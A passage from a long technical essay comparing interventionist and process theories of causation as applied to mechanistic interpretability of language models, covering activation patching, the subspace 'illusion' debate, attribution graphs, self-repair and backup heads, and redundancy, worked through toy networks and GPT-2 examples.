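| Residual stream, direction found | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of 100% removes the model's preference for the right name, and a larger fall reverses it. All three patches in the residual stream reverse the preference. In the MLP, patching the direction has a sizeable effect only if the researchers include the part of it that doesn't affect the output. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the preference for the right name.

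Makelov and colleagues think the same thing happens when researchers edit facts in a model. Meng and colleagues had changed MLP weights in GPT-2 XL to change its answers, and later work found that such edits succeed even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. In layers 20 to 35, the edits are nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction of the MLP's activation, and removing the ignored part of that direction almost eliminates the effect. An edit can evidently work by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, so its success is poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

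### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the mathematics but reject the term "illusion". Natural activations will usually vary in directions that the next layer ignores, because nothing in training prevents it. They regard this as a fact about the geometry of networks that interpretability methods should be able to discover.

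Wu and colleagues argue that good directions, as well as bad ones, can fail the test of removing the part that doesn't affect the output. A small network from the original paper turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The signal clearly travels through h₃. But part of the direction (0, 0, 1) doesn't affect the output, and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching along (0, 0, 1) gives the correct output, 5, while patching along (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives only 1.8.

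This result depends on using a vector shorter than 1 in a rule that requires length 1. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales the vector and expect this to make matters worse, but rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1 brings the output back to 5. The test still doesn't help in this network, with or without rescaling, because the illusory direction (1, 1, 0) also leaves a multiple of (0, 0.4, 0.2) and also gives 5. The test did separate the two cases in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has many dimensions.

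Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. Changing the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything, given that the model does the task with 91.6% accuracy. They add that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can be trivial. If the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components often share a job, so a component is important if changing it reliably removes nearly half of the model's preference for the right name. For factual recall, Wu and colleagues point out that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and probably wouldn't work on others. That seems right, but it doesn't apply to the name task, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentences.

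We also have to choose how to describe the activation. In the example with u and w, we could use its coordinate s along (1, 1) and its coordinate d along (1, −1). The output depends on s − d, and s and d are always equal because w is always 0. On this description, the component has two active influences that always cancel, like the contraceptive pill's two effects on blood clots. Patching s while holding d fixed satisfies all of Woodward's conditions, and s is a direct cause of the output. So the interventionist account does not count the patch as a mistake, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network normally controls its output by changing s.

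Makelov and colleagues can't conclusively rule out cancelling influences in GPT-2, but they give good reasons to doubt them. They argue that such a direction should exist in almost any MLP that lies between two components passing a signal through the residual stream, and that it would be odd if all of those MLPs had a hidden role. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which makes it hard to attribute the direction to anything the MLP had learned. The two groups largely agree on where the signal is. When Wu and colleagues ran their own search, they got the intended answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream after layer 8, and 4% of the time in the MLP.

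### Unstated assumptions

If researchers conclude from a patch that changed the answer that they have found how the model gets the answer, they are assuming that the patch didn't open a route the model doesn't otherwise use. Statisticians use the term "identification assumptions" for conditions like this, which must hold for the causal claim to follow from the result. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited how often interpretability papers state these assumptions.

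They began with ten well-known papers, chosen to cover different methods, and one person coded them. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating what else had to be true for the claim to hold, and three more did so in part. The two that kept such scores separate from causal claims both studied how the scores can fail, and one of them was the paper on the subspace illusion.

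Two people then coded 30 papers. Again, neither found a section on identification assumptions, but they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they were very unlikely to find one. Between 19 and 26 papers relied on a score in this way, depending on how the auditors settled disagreements. The coders often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

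The audit is best read as a set of examples, which is how Lin and Liu describe the first ten papers. Some of its coding seems harsh. For example, it records no test of assumptions in Wang and colleagues' paper, although they searched for sets of heads that would expose gaps in their circuit and reported large gaps. But Lin and Liu reasonably recommend that authors say whether their claim is causal, list what it assumes, test at least one assumption or say what would count against it, and explain what would change if it were false.

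### What the network can do and what it does

An off-distribution run is still a run of the actual network. If the activation (0, 1) changes the output, the network responds that way to (0, 1), and anyone who wants to control the output can use this. Claims about what a network can do therefore remain valid even when the intervention is unnatural, and so do claims about a single equation, such as that the weight from h₃ to the output is 1.

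Claims about what the network ordinarily does are harder to defend. The patch on the MLP in layer 8 shows that a change there can push GPT-2 towards the wrong name, but not that GPT-2 ordinarily keeps track of names there. Ablation has the same weakness. Zeroing a component may ruin the answer because later layers needed its information, or only because they received a combination of values that never ordinarily occurs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* prefers patching between similar prompts partly because it tends to disturb the network less than ablation does.

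Patching a direction can't by itself show that the network normally uses it, so researchers also need to examine runs they haven't edited. Makelov and colleagues did this for their direction in the residual stream. In unedited runs, activations along it differed strongly depending on which name came first, and the S-inhibition heads wrote to it. It was also close to the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, with a cosine of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

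Even then, "normally" means only on the prompts tested. An activation that stays at 0 in every sentence about Mary and John may be active in a sentence about something else.

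## What would a process account follow inside a network?

In the process account, momentum is what passes between two billiard balls when they collide. Mueller asks what the equivalent would be inside a language model. He suggests an answer for some older kinds of network but leaves the question open for the transformer. The answers considered here are reconstructions from Salmon's and Dowe's definitions, and neither Mueller nor the other interpretability researchers discussed below propose them as theories of causation.

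According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal processes, the philosopher John Norton warned that anyone free to invent conserved quantities can tailor one to make any process count as causal. So for each candidate quantity, it matters whether researchers find that the network conserves it or adopt a rule that guarantees it does.

### From electric charge to information

Energy and charge are the safest candidates, because both are conserved in the physical machine that runs the network. But neither tracks what the network computes. In the small network with y = 3h + 0k, an ordinary program fetches k from memory, multiplies it by zero and adds the product to the total. Every step takes energy, so an unbroken series of physical interactions links k to y, even though k makes no difference to y. The chalk on the cue ball raises the same problem. And if another chip used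 a low voltage where this one uses a high one, the charges would move differently but the network would compute the same thing.

Mueller's own suggestion concerns recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a state vector from each step to the next. He proposes describing causes as components that write to this state or erase from it. In one common design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), each number c in the state changes by the rule

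c_new = p · c_old + q · g

where g is a proposed new value, and p and q are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. If p is 1 and q is 0, c passes through unchanged, and over a stretch of text where this keeps happening it behaves like Salmon's transmitted quantity. But if p is 0.5 and q is 0, a value of 4 drops to 2 and nothing else gains the missing 2. When a billiard ball loses momentum, something else gains it. The state of an LSTM can persist, but the network doesn't conserve it.

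The closest thing to a conserved quantity in a transformer is the residual stream, which ends as the exact sum of the original token vector and everything the components have added. This follows from the architecture. But the sum only records what was added, and doesn't show that anything was conserved. When an attention head copies "France" to the end of the prompt, the earlier position loses nothing, and when an MLP layer adds a vector, nothing else shrinks to compensate.

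It is also unclear what has arrived at the end. If one component adds 3 to a number in the stream and a later one subtracts 3 from it, the final vector is the same as if neither had done anything. The two contributions remain separate only in the researcher's records. David Fair's energy-transfer theory has a similar difficulty, because it has to identify the energy in the effect as the same energy that was in the cause.

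The philosopher John Collier has developed the idea that causation is the transfer of information, which seems better suited to a computer. But networks don't conserve information either. Copying duplicates it, and a ReLU can destroy it. In the small network, inputs of −1 and −2 both make h equal 0, so every later layer gives the same output for both. Activations can also contain information that doesn't affect anything, as probes regularly show.

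### Relevance, which a rule conserves

Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method first developed for image classifiers, does have a conservation law. It starts with the network's output score and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, until every input has a share. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, then input i receives

(zᵢⱼ / sum of all zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the input's activation multiplied by its weight. The shares always add up to Rⱼ because of the denominator.

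Suppose three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −1 to a neuron whose value and relevance are both 3. This rule assigns them relevances of 3, 1 and −1. Another version counts only positive contributions and assigns 2.25, 0.75 and 0. Both versions conserve the total of 3, so conservation doesn't determine which one divides the credit correctly. With y = 3h − 3k, where the contributions are 6 and −6, the denominator is zero and the basic rule is undefined. Practical versions avoid this by adding a small number to the denominator, but then relevance is no longer exactly conserved. Relevance scores may still be a useful summary of what a network did, but they are the kind of quantity Norton warned about.

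### Is a patched activation a mark?

Salmon's earlier theory required only a mark, and a patch closely resembles one because a researcher makes a local change and looks for it further along. Suppose the patch adds a vector δ to the residual stream after layer 9. If no later component responded, the stream would differ by exactly δ at every later layer, as Salmon's definition requires. In practice, later heads and MLPs turn the change into other changes. By the last layer, a difference between two countries has become a difference between two cities. Only the part of the patch that passes straight down the stream is a mark in Salmon's sense, and the changes made by the heads and MLPs are more like a series of collisions.

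Salmon requires only that a causal process be *capable* of transmitting a mark. This requirement is too weak to show what happened in a particular run, because even the unused route in the interpretability illusion would count as causal.

### Adding up a single run

Researchers can give up on conservation and still describe the run that actually happened. Direct logit attribution does this for the last step of a transformer. Since the final vector is a sum, the difference between two logits is also a sum, with one term for each component. Suppose head A contributes 3 to the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Berlin", an MLP layer contributes 1, head B contributes −1, and nothing else contributes anything:

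3 + 1 − 1 = 3

This takes one run, and the researcher changes nothing in it.

The calculation requires a simplification, because a transformer divides the final vector by a measure of its size before computing the logits, and that size depends on all the components together. The terms add up only if the researcher freezes this divisor at its value in the actual run. Suppose the raw contributions were 6, 2 and −2, and the divisor was 2. Deleting the MLP's contribution of 2 leaves 4, so with the divisor frozen, the logit difference falls from 3 to 2, a drop equal to the MLP's score of 1. But deleting it may also shrink the vector. If the divisor falls to 1.6, the logit difference is 2.5, so the drop is only half the score.

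The example also shows that these scores involve what-if claims. Head A's score of 3 is the amount by which the logit difference would fall if we deleted A's term and held everything else fixed. The score is both A's contribution and the effect of a particular intervention, which nobody needs to carry out because simple arithmetic gives the result.

Direct logit attribution measures only what each component adds to the final sum. An S-inhibition head helps GPT-2 small choose "Mary" mainly by changing where the name movers attend, so the name movers' scores include most of its influence. To attribute that influence to the S-inhibition head, researchers have to trace the computation further back.

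### Routes back from the answer

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, start from the vector that yields the prediction and ask which of the vectors added together to make it were important. They keep those above a threshold, ask the same question about each vector those came from, and continue back to the prompt. If y is the sum and z one of the vectors in it, they define

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

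where ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in y. The importance of z is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all the vectors in the sum.

If we treat the earlier contributions of 3, 1 and −1 as vectors with one number each, their proximities to the total of 3 are 3, 1 and 0. Here is how the different methods would divide the credit:

| Method | Head A | MLP | Head B | Total |
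|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Relevance, basic rule | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Relevance, positive contributions only | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 3 |
| Importance in information flow routes | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

Head B gets no importance, although the total would have been 4 without it. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a component that lowers the right answer's logit might still be close to the sum in other respects. Mueller notes that Ferrando and Voita's idea resembles the conserved-quantity theory, but objects that similarity is only a proxy for causal influence and may fail to pick out the parts that caused the answer.

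Ferrando and Voita report that the method takes 5 seconds for 50 of the Mary and John sentences, while an automated search by patching takes 8 minutes. In GPT-2 small, the routes consist largely of the heads that Wang and colleagues had found, plus several that appear in nearly every route but not in the patching circuit. Patching had missed these extra heads because they are about equally active on the Mary and John sentences and on sentences with three different names. They therefore drop out when Ferrando and Voita subtract the results for the three-name sentences.

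Ferrando and Voita also use their method to criticise patching. In an earlier study of GPT-2 small, researchers gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be higher than 32. For comparison, they used sentences whose first year ended in 01. But the same heads are important in those sentences too, presumably because the model still has to avoid 00. When Ferrando and Voita changed the 01 to 00, the heads became less important. They conclude that patching is fragile and subjective. An interventionist would say that the two comparisons correspond to different what-if questions and should give different answers, though researchers who choose a comparison carelessly may not notice which question they are testing.

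They found that in a larger model, Llama 2-7B, attention and MLP layers contribute almost nothing at the first full stop in a text, except in the first and last few layers. In between, the residual stream at that position passes from layer to layer nearly unchanged. This is surprisingly close to Salmon's picture of a process that travels undisturbed.

The routes leave out a good deal of the computation. Ferrando and Voita set the threshold between 0.01 and 0.04 in their examples, and a higher threshold discards more. They also treat each head's attention weights as fixed, so a route can show that a head moved something from "Mary" to the end of the sentence but not why the head attended to "Mary". *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, uses the routes alongside path patching because the routes don't need carefully matched prompts. According to the paper, however,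 they tend to give larger circuits with more generic components, and the method is too new for researchers to know what to expect of it.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs break the computation into smaller, more readable pieces. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a second network to imitate a language model's MLP layers using millions of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors, and add error terms to correct the imitation's errors. The resulting model matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt.

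Because of the freezing, the input to each feature is a plain sum. If feature s has activation aₛ and its connection to feature t has weight w, the edge between them is

edge from s to t = aₛ · w

and all the edges into t add up to its input. The researchers then prune the graph, which typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained.

The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the matching initials, and from those features to the answer. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show.

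The share of the computation that the graphs capture depends on how it is measured. Without the error terms, the largest imitation of an 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts, which were limited to those where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. On one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back through features to the prompt's tokens. The rest started in error terms, which have no inputs and so are unexplained.

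Frozen attention is a more serious limitation for some tasks. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this prediction depends on the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases the graphs are essentially useless.

Attribution graphs normally show only active features, so they also omit mechanisms that work by keeping a feature inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, other features suppress the "can't answer" features when the prompt names someone familiar to the model. The model's answer depends partly on that inactivity, much as the plant's death depended on the gardener's neglect. Dowe would deny on principle that either is a genuine cause. The graphs' omission is a practical limitation that the researchers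 want to fix.

An advocate of the process account should worry most about the imitation itself. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with separate features for each layer has a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version collapses them all into features at the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read. But if the original model builds up the signal layer by layer, the graph skips steps that took place and so misdescribes how the model produced the output, even if it reproduces that output exactly. Machamer and colleagues would say that such a graph lacks productive continuity.

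### Does tracing depend on intervention?

That is why Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by changing the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one set of paths for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added two numbers ending in 9. But reversing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning would predict.

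Across many pairs of features, the first feature's influence on the second in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first on the second. When the researchers made the same change to the original model and to the imitation, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The checks on individual graphs are also fairly easy to pass, because the researchers usually choose the layers where a change has the largest effect. They also freeze the attention patterns, so these checks can't detect influences that work by redirecting attention. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly says that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps, and the open-source package *circuit-tracer* lets users set features to new values to check what a graph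 implies.

Ferrando and Voita don't intervene on the network, and they count this as an advantage because later components can compensate for an intervention. But their main evidence that the routes they identify are correct is that their method recovers circuits other researchers found by patching.

A process account can use interventions as evidence without becoming an interventionist account. A plumber can close a valve to find out which pipe was carrying the water, but the water was already flowing through that pipe before she touched anything. Researchers similarly use interventions on attribution graphs as evidence that the imitation follows the same route as the model.

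An attribution graph contains what-if claims even before anyone tests it. Each edge is an activation multiplied by a weight, and the weight is the rate at which the second feature's input would change if the first feature changed and everything else stayed frozen. Machamer and colleagues could reply that these claims are true because of the multiplication the network carries out, and not the other way round. It is hard to see what would settle this in a network, since the same line of code determines both the multiplication and which what-if claims are true.

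The process account has more trouble with relevance, as it did with the chalk. Suppose one component contributes 3 to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Berlin" on every prompt about a capital, and another contributes 3 only when the country is France. The two have identical scores on a single France prompt, though only the second helps explain why the model answers differently for France and Germany. A researcher has to check another prompt to tell them apart, as Ferrando and Voita did when they subtracted the results for sentences with three names.

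## Where do the two accounts disagree about the same network?

In many networks the two accounts pick out the same components. For example, if y = 3h and h is 2, removing h changes the output, and h supplied the output's value of 6. The accounts can disagree when a network contains backups or duplicates, or when it works by keeping something switched off. Three networks small enough to check by hand show how. Suppose each one gives a certain answer whenever y is above zero. The conclusions attributed to the process account are again reconstructions.

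### A backup that takes over

The first network has a main unit M and a backup B:

M = ReLU(x),  B = ReLU(x − M),  y = M + B

If x is 1, then M is 1, B is 0 and y is 1. If we set M to 0, B becomes ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 and y stays at 1, so ablating M has no effect on the output. This is preemption, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's would otherwise have broken. A process theorist would still conclude that M produced the answer, because M supplied the whole output in the unedited run.

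y can depend on M even though the ablation has zero effect. Setting M to 2 raises y to 2, because B can't go below zero to compensate. M is therefore a total cause of y by Woodward's definition, which requires only that some intervention on M changes y. The ablation doesn't show this dependence because it only compares M = 1 with M = 0, and y is the same for both.

In GPT-2 small, the backup name mover heads that Wang and colleagues found resemble B, because they mostly take over when someone ablates the name movers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that despite their name, these heads sometimes move names in more general text without any ablation. They also began moving names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Both sets of heads seem to respond to the same signal, and the name movers come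 earlier.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B. They used 1,209 prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer also disrupts later layers that rely on it. But later layers can also compensate. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. In the middle layers, such changes made up for about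 70% of the loss. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the cause of backup heads.

Some of that 70% comes from reduced cancellation rather than from backups. Late MLP layers often lower the logit of the token that attention layers promote, and they lower it less once the promotion is gone. If one component adds 10 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 7, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 3 even though no other component has replaced the first. A process theorist would distinguish this from preemption because the later component was active in the unedited run and cancelled part of the contribution, but the size of the drop after an ablation doesn't distinguish the two cases.

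Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B, and looked for compensation. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair for many later heads across several models, but it was incomplete, and the amount varied widely from one token to the next for the same head. Sometimes the logit rose after the ablation.

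One source of self-repair is that an ablation shrinks the number the final vector is divided by, which amplifies whatever is left. This offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough indication. It can happen even to heads in the last layer, which have no later component to compensate for them. This kind of repair looks like a side effect of the arithmetic, although Rushing and Nanda had first assumed that models repair themselves on purpose.

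Cancellation is also common without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exact opposites. When the researchers removed one layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer's output shifted towards the missing contribution, and in some layers it pointed partly in its direction. So a layer can cancel part of the previous layer's contribution in a normal run and replace part of it after an ablation. The researchers didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, so it probably doesn't explain the backup name movers.

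Not every circuit has a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent the difference between living and non-living things, describes a search for backups in four models. After removing a circuit with a faithfulness score of at least 0.85, the researchers searched the rest of each network for a replacement. The best one they found scored 0.0004.

### Holding the backup still

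Interventionists can reach the process theorist's verdict on M by asking about actual causation, which concerns what caused an effect on a particular occasion. In Woodward's version, we choose a route from X to Y and hold the off-route variables that affect Y at their actual values. If changing X would then change Y, X's actual value was an actual cause of Y's. In the small network, the route runs straight from M to y. With B held at its actual value of 0, setting M to 0 lowers y to 0, so M was an actual cause of the answer.

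Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl have published several versions of a similar definition. In the one Halpern adopted in his 2016 book, *Actual Causality*, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if

1. X did have the value x, and the outcome did occur;
2. we can choose some other variables (possibly none) and hold them at their actual values, so that changing X would prevent the outcome;
3. X contains nothing superfluous, meaning that no smaller part of it would pass the same test.

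McGrath and colleagues suggest using Halpern's framework to decide whether the responsible component is the layer that acts in the intact network or the one that compensates after an ablation. In the small network, the responsible component is M. B is not an actual cause, because M supplies 1 whatever we do to B, so the network gives the same answer.

This test puts the network in a state it would never reach without intervention, since M and B are never both 0 when x is 1. That is harmless here because y receives only M and B, and both are normally 0 when x is 0. In a transformer, it is harder to be sure that later layers can handle the combination of frozen and recomputed values.

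### Two signals where one would do

In the second network, two signals arrive together:

y = min(1, A₁ + A₂)

For signals of 0 and 1, this is an OR gate. If both signals are 1, the output is overdetermined, as when two rocks hit the bottle at the same moment. Ablating one signal at a time then suggests that neither matters. Freezing doesn't help either, because y stays at 1 as long as A₂ does.

Woodward therefore allows us to set off-route variables to other values, provided that those values would not have changed the effect while the candidate cause kept its actual value. With A₁ at 1, setting A₂ to 0 leaves y at 1, so the change is allowed. Removing A₁ then lowers y to 0, so A₁ is an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so is A₂. In Halpern's 2016 version, the cause is the pair of signals, and each signal is part of that cause.

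The process account also counts both, because both signals reach the unit that computes y. It is harder to determine on this account how much each contributed. The signals add up to 2 but the output is only 1, and giving each half the credit would be a rule we had chosen, like the rules for dividing relevance.

Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers had found preemption in large language models, but not simultaneous overdetermination. He noted that components that push towards the same answer usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. Several later experiments come close to a counterexample.

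Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for OR gates in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. They classed a connection as part of an OR gate if a denoising search found it but a noising search missed it. Removing one such connection had little effect on the output, and connections into the same gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function. These results resemble overdetermination more than preemption. In the network with M and B, denoising finds M but not B, because B is 0 in the clean run and copying a 0 restores nothing. But the classification depends on how many connections each search keeps, and Chen and colleagues warn that a mismatch between the searches can put ordinary additive connections in the wrong class.

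Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) report the nearest case in a bigger model in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. In Llama-3.1-8B they found six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They measured the effect of removing neurons by KL divergence, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Across 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing all six gave a median divergence of 4.99. The median was only 0.053 when they kept those six and four others that rank among the most important neurons on more than 20% of prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the same layers. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, but removing several disrupted the prediction. They call this "redundant voting".

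A vote may not be overdetermined in the strict sense, because there may be no single neuron that could decide it alone. The redundancy may also come partly from measuring probabilities rather than logits. Suppose six neurons each add 1 logit to a word's lead over its only rival. The word's probability is 99.8% with all six, 99.3% with five and 50% with none. Removing one of the six hardly changes the probability, even though each adds the same amount to the lead.

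Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured logits and tested every subset of 12 chosen neurons in three small models. The questions needed two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to his enemy, Scar. Patching in activations from a question about the hero changed the preferred answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Patching all 12 neurons changed the answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone.

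This shows that there were two ways to change the answer, not that the original answer had two sufficient causes. We should expect separate subsets when effects add up and the preferred answer has a small lead. If "Scar" leads by 1.8 and intervening on each neuron reduces that lead by 0.5, intervening on any four of the 12 will reverse the preference. Yavuz did find separate subsets mostly where the lead was small, though he chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.

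When causes overdetermine an effect, removing them together also has a larger effect than the sum of removing each alone, and these subsets don't show that pattern. In y = min(1, A₁ + A₂), removing either input alone has an effect of 0, while removing both has an effect of 1. Yavuz found that removing a group of neurons had on average about 80% of the summed effect of removing its members individually. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), a study of a model trained on gene activity, reports that removing two related features had 74% of their summed effect, and removing three had 59%. If two features were backups or duplicates, removing the second should do more damage once the first is gone, yet the paper interprets these results as redundancy.

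A convincing demonstration would need two components such that removing either changes nothing, removing both destroys the behaviour, and removing one doesn't change the other's activation. The last condition rules out a backup that becomes active when the other component is removed. Neurons in the same layer automatically meet this condition because they can't affect each other, but Shilov and colleagues' six neurons are in six different layers. None of these experiments establishes all three conditions in a large model, so Mueller's caveat still seems right.

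### How many experiments would it take?

In principle, testing for actual causation means trying every set of other components that we might hold fixed. For one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, there are 2¹⁴³ such sets, or about 10⁴³. Even within the 26-head circuit, each head has 2²⁵ sets, or about 34 million. Yavuz could try every subset because 12 neurons have only 4,096.

We can sometimes work out what to freeze from the network's structure. To test whether a head contributes directly to the output, we hold everything else at its actual value, which takes one extra run per head. Rushing and Nanda recommend path patching, or freezing the divisor during an ablation, to reduce misleading self-repair. Longer routes are harder to test because there are so many of them. If a route can pass through any one head in each layer or skip the layer, GPT-2 small has 13¹², or about 23 trillion, even without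 counting MLPs and token positions.

Mueller proposes a greedy search as a compromise. The researcher selects the component with the largest effect, then looks for the next one given that choice. This can find preempted backups, because B has an effect once M is gone. It may miss A₁ and A₂, since neither has an effect alone. For such cases he recommends ablating a component when it is active and injecting a high activation when it is not. Like denoising, the injection reveals A₁ when both signals are 0. Chen and colleagues similarly combine noising and denoising, which takes roughly twice as much computation as one search.

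Injecting activations would also find B, since setting B to 1 when x is 0 raises y to 1. This helps list everything that can produce the answer, but it doesn't show whether M or B produced it when x was 1. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) uses a standard with the same limitation, counting a parameter as relevant if changing it affects the behaviour under at least one ablation of the model. B is relevant by that standard because changing it affects y once M is removed. Mueller suggests first building small networks with known preemption and overdetermination to check whether a search method finds them.

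Redundancy may also depend on the stage of training. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports that removing one or two heads destroyed copying in small models early in training, but that large models later in training required removing three.

### A cause that works through silence

The third network has a unit P that would stop the output, and a unit D that stops P:

D = ReLU(x),  P = ReLU(1 − D),  y = ReLU(1 − P)

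If x is 1, then D is 1, P is 0 and y is 1. Setting D to 0 raises P to 1, which lowers y to 0. An interventionist readily counts this double prevention as causation, because y depends on D. A process theorist would object that P, the only unit between D and y, is 0. The output gets its value from the constant 1 in its own formula, and D only keeps P from cancelling it. Dowe would call this quasi-causation.

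| Network | Ablating one component | Actual causes, with off-route variables set as Woodward allows | Causes on the process account |
|---|---|---|---|
| M with backup B | Removing M changes nothing | M | M |
| A₁ and A₂ | Removing either changes nothing | A₁ and A₂ | A₁ and A₂ |
| D stops P | Removing D lowers y to 0 | D | Not D |

Actual causation reconciles the two accounts on preemption and overdetermination, but it can't reconcile them here. Attribution graphs give the same result as the process account because they omit inactive features. The edge from P to y would have a value of 0 × (−1) = 0, so the graph has no path from D to the answer.

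However, the process verdict depends on how we describe P. Let Q = 1 − P, which leaves the calculation unchanged. Then Q = min(1, D) and y = Q, so D's value of 1 passes to Q and then to y, and every variable on the path is active. A process theorist could reply that the network contains a neuron with the value P but none with the value Q. This reply is reasonable for a neuron that really is switched off, but less convincing for an attention head, whose output has no natural "off" value. Researchers who use mean ablation already treat the average as the baseline. The interventionist verdict is the same under both descriptions.

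The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work in a similar way. They write to the vector that determines where the name movers attend, and this reduces attention to "John". A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so "Mary" gets a larger share. If the two names have equal scores, each gets half of the attention. If the S-inhibition heads lower John's score by 3, Mary's share rises to

1 / (1 + e⁻³) ≈ 95%

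although her own score hasn't changed. The S-inhibition heads help the model answer "Mary" by stopping something that would have drawn attention away from her.

This case is less clear-cut than the small network, where the connection to the answer ran through a silent unit. The S-inhibition heads write a vector that the name movers read, and an unbroken series of calculations leads from there to the output. A process theorist who accepts any such series would say these heads help produce the answer. One who thinks the name itself must pass from cause to effect would count only the name movers, which carry "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Salmon and Dowe don't settle which is right, because they never had to say what passes between attention heads. An interventionist can credit the S-inhibition heads without settling this, because patching their outputs changes the answer.

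### The boulder and the hiker

Prevention also causes trouble when researchers join several causal claims into a chain. Mueller borrows another of Hall's examples, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. His survival depends on his ducking, and his ducking depends on the boulder. But his survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because without it he would have been safe anyway. If R is the boulder, K the ducking and S his survival, we can write

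K = ReLU(R),  S = 1 − ReLU(R − K)

With R at 1, K and S are both 1. Setting K to 0 lowers S to 0, but setting R to 0 leaves S at 1.

Neither account has to say that the boulder saved the hiker. If we hold K at 1 and remove the boulder, S is still 1, so the boulder fails the test for actual causation. On the process account, the boulder helped produce the ducking, since light from it reached the hiker's eyes. But the ducking only prevented a death, so the productive chain ends with the ducking.

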